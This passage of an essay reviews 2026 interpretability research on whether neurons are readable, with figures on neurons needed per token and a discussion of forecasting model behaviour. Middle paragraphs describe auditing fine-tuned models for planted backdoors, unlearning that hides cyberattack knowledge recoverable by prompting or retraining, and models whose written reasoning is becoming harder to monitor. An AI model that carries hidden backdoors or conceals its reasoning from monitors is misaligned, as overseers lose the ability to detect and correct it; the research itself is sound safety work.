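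*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the old image model mainly to design flaws and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

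Cammarata reports something similar for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to cover "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

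Other work supports parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a second network do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model activates for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron's effect is easy to describe because it adds the name "John" in both cases. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to it.

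A clear label for each neuron doesn't make a whole computation easy to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active 8% or so of the neurons in selected parts of one model, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose in every family:

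| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Part of this rise may come from the test itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9% of the loss is smaller for them. For example, if the small model's loss is 3.0 and the large model's is 2.0, the allowances are 0.087 and 0.058. This difference seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold increase, but it could explain much of the increase in Granite.

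The two findings are compatible. Suppose, using a figure from Cammarata's audits, that 3% of the neurons in use remain unexplained at every model size. That would be 420 neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 8,600 in the largest. To keep the number at 420 in the largest model, researchers would have to explain 99.85% of the neurons instead of 97%. Larger models are therefore probably still harder to explain completely. But an observer with a narrow question, such as whether an agent is looking for doors or red things, may need to understand only the few neurons that select the target, and clearer neurons make that easier.

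### Forecasts made from the inside

In a response to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate problems before anyone encountered them. Clear successes are hard to find. The line-break research by Gurnee and colleagues came close, because knowing how certain heads count characters led them to the disruptive effect of "@@", but this was a tiny error in one well-understood mechanism.

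Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came closer to a safety test by comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. Some of the models had backdoors, which made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor if nobody thinks of the trigger, so inspecting the weights has a clear advantage here. But researchers had planted these behaviours, and the auditor had the base model to compare against. A goal that develops gradually over a long reinforcement-learning run would be harder to isolate.

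They also examined "unlearning", further training that is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. An observer who saw only the model's wrong answers would predict that it couldn't help an attacker, but one who had seen its neurons would expect that the right prompt or a little more training might bring the knowledge back. Inspection should be able to correct forecasts like the first one, which extend to situations the tests didn't include.

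For simpler tasks, inspection doesn't always beat methods that take less effort. The neurons Shone and Dunlap chose detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, with more work on monitoring models and on finding out why they misbehaved. These investigations mostly begin after something has gone wrong, although the team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

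Lindsey considers internal inspection urgent partly because developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out, which may become less informative. That could also make models harder to predict. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Internal inspection therefore has to improve just to make up for the information lost from written reasoning.

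### What a theory of learning could predict

A good theory could in principle make forecasts before training begins. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about developing such a theory because researchers know a network's design, data, objective and weight-update rule, and can record every weight and gradient at every step. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study. In their view, the obstacle is complexity, since millions or billions of weights affect one another in ways that are hard to calculate.

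Simon and colleagues compare the theory they expect to mechanics in physics, and call it "learning mechanics". Parts of it already exist. Mathematicians can solve the training of very simple networks exactly, much as physicists can solve the motion of a spring. Other calculations become manageable if researchers assume the network is infinitely wide. Researchers can also carry some training settings over from small models to large ones, which reduces trial and error on the large ones. Simon and colleagues hope the theory will eventually guide dataset design and help regulators by identifying which quantities matter.

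The proposed theory would describe average behaviour and deliberately leave out detail. Boyle's law, one of the proposal's comparisons from physics, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume without tracking any molecule. A similar law for networks could be used to predict how quickly an agent learns to reach a red door in a maze, but not whether it will seek doors or red things. Whether a neuron's activity represents doors or redness depends on how that activity relates to things in the world, which the usual training statistics don't include.

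A theory might still forecast which feature the agent would learn first if researchers listed redness and being a door as separate features and measured how easily a network learns each. Making that list is difficult. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a simple description of real data. For internet text, nobody knows which features to include. Such a theory would therefore work best together with interpretability, which can suggest features. Simon and colleagues compare the relationship between the two fields to that between physics and biology.

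### Whether the tools can keep up

A wider gap between objective and algorithm makes behaviour harder to predict only if an observer's other knowledge doesn't improve enough to compensate. Suppose that in each generation of agents, half seek doors and half seek red things. Forecasts based on the objective alone get a Brier score of 0.25 every time. If inspection identifies the right goal 70% of the time in one generation and 90% in the next, an observer who states those probabilities improves from 0.21 to 0.09, even if the second generation's algorithm takes twice as long to describe. If accuracy instead falls to 60% because the newer agents are harder to read, the score worsens to 0.24 and inspection adds almost nothing.

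More capable AI may speed up the inspection of models as well as make the models more complicated. Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to write and test descriptions of neurons at a scale that would take people far too long. Greater capability can also make a model harder to observe, as it does when the model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning.

Most published results measure how well a tool explains a model, so they don't show whether better inspection makes up for any decline in how well the objective and training data predict behaviour. A direct comparison would give one group of forecasters the objective and the training data, and give another group the weights as well. Both groups would assign probabilities to a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations before anyone tested it there. Repeating this over several generations of models, with the same kinds of question,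 would show whether the second group's advantage grows fast enough to offset any decline in the first group's accuracy.
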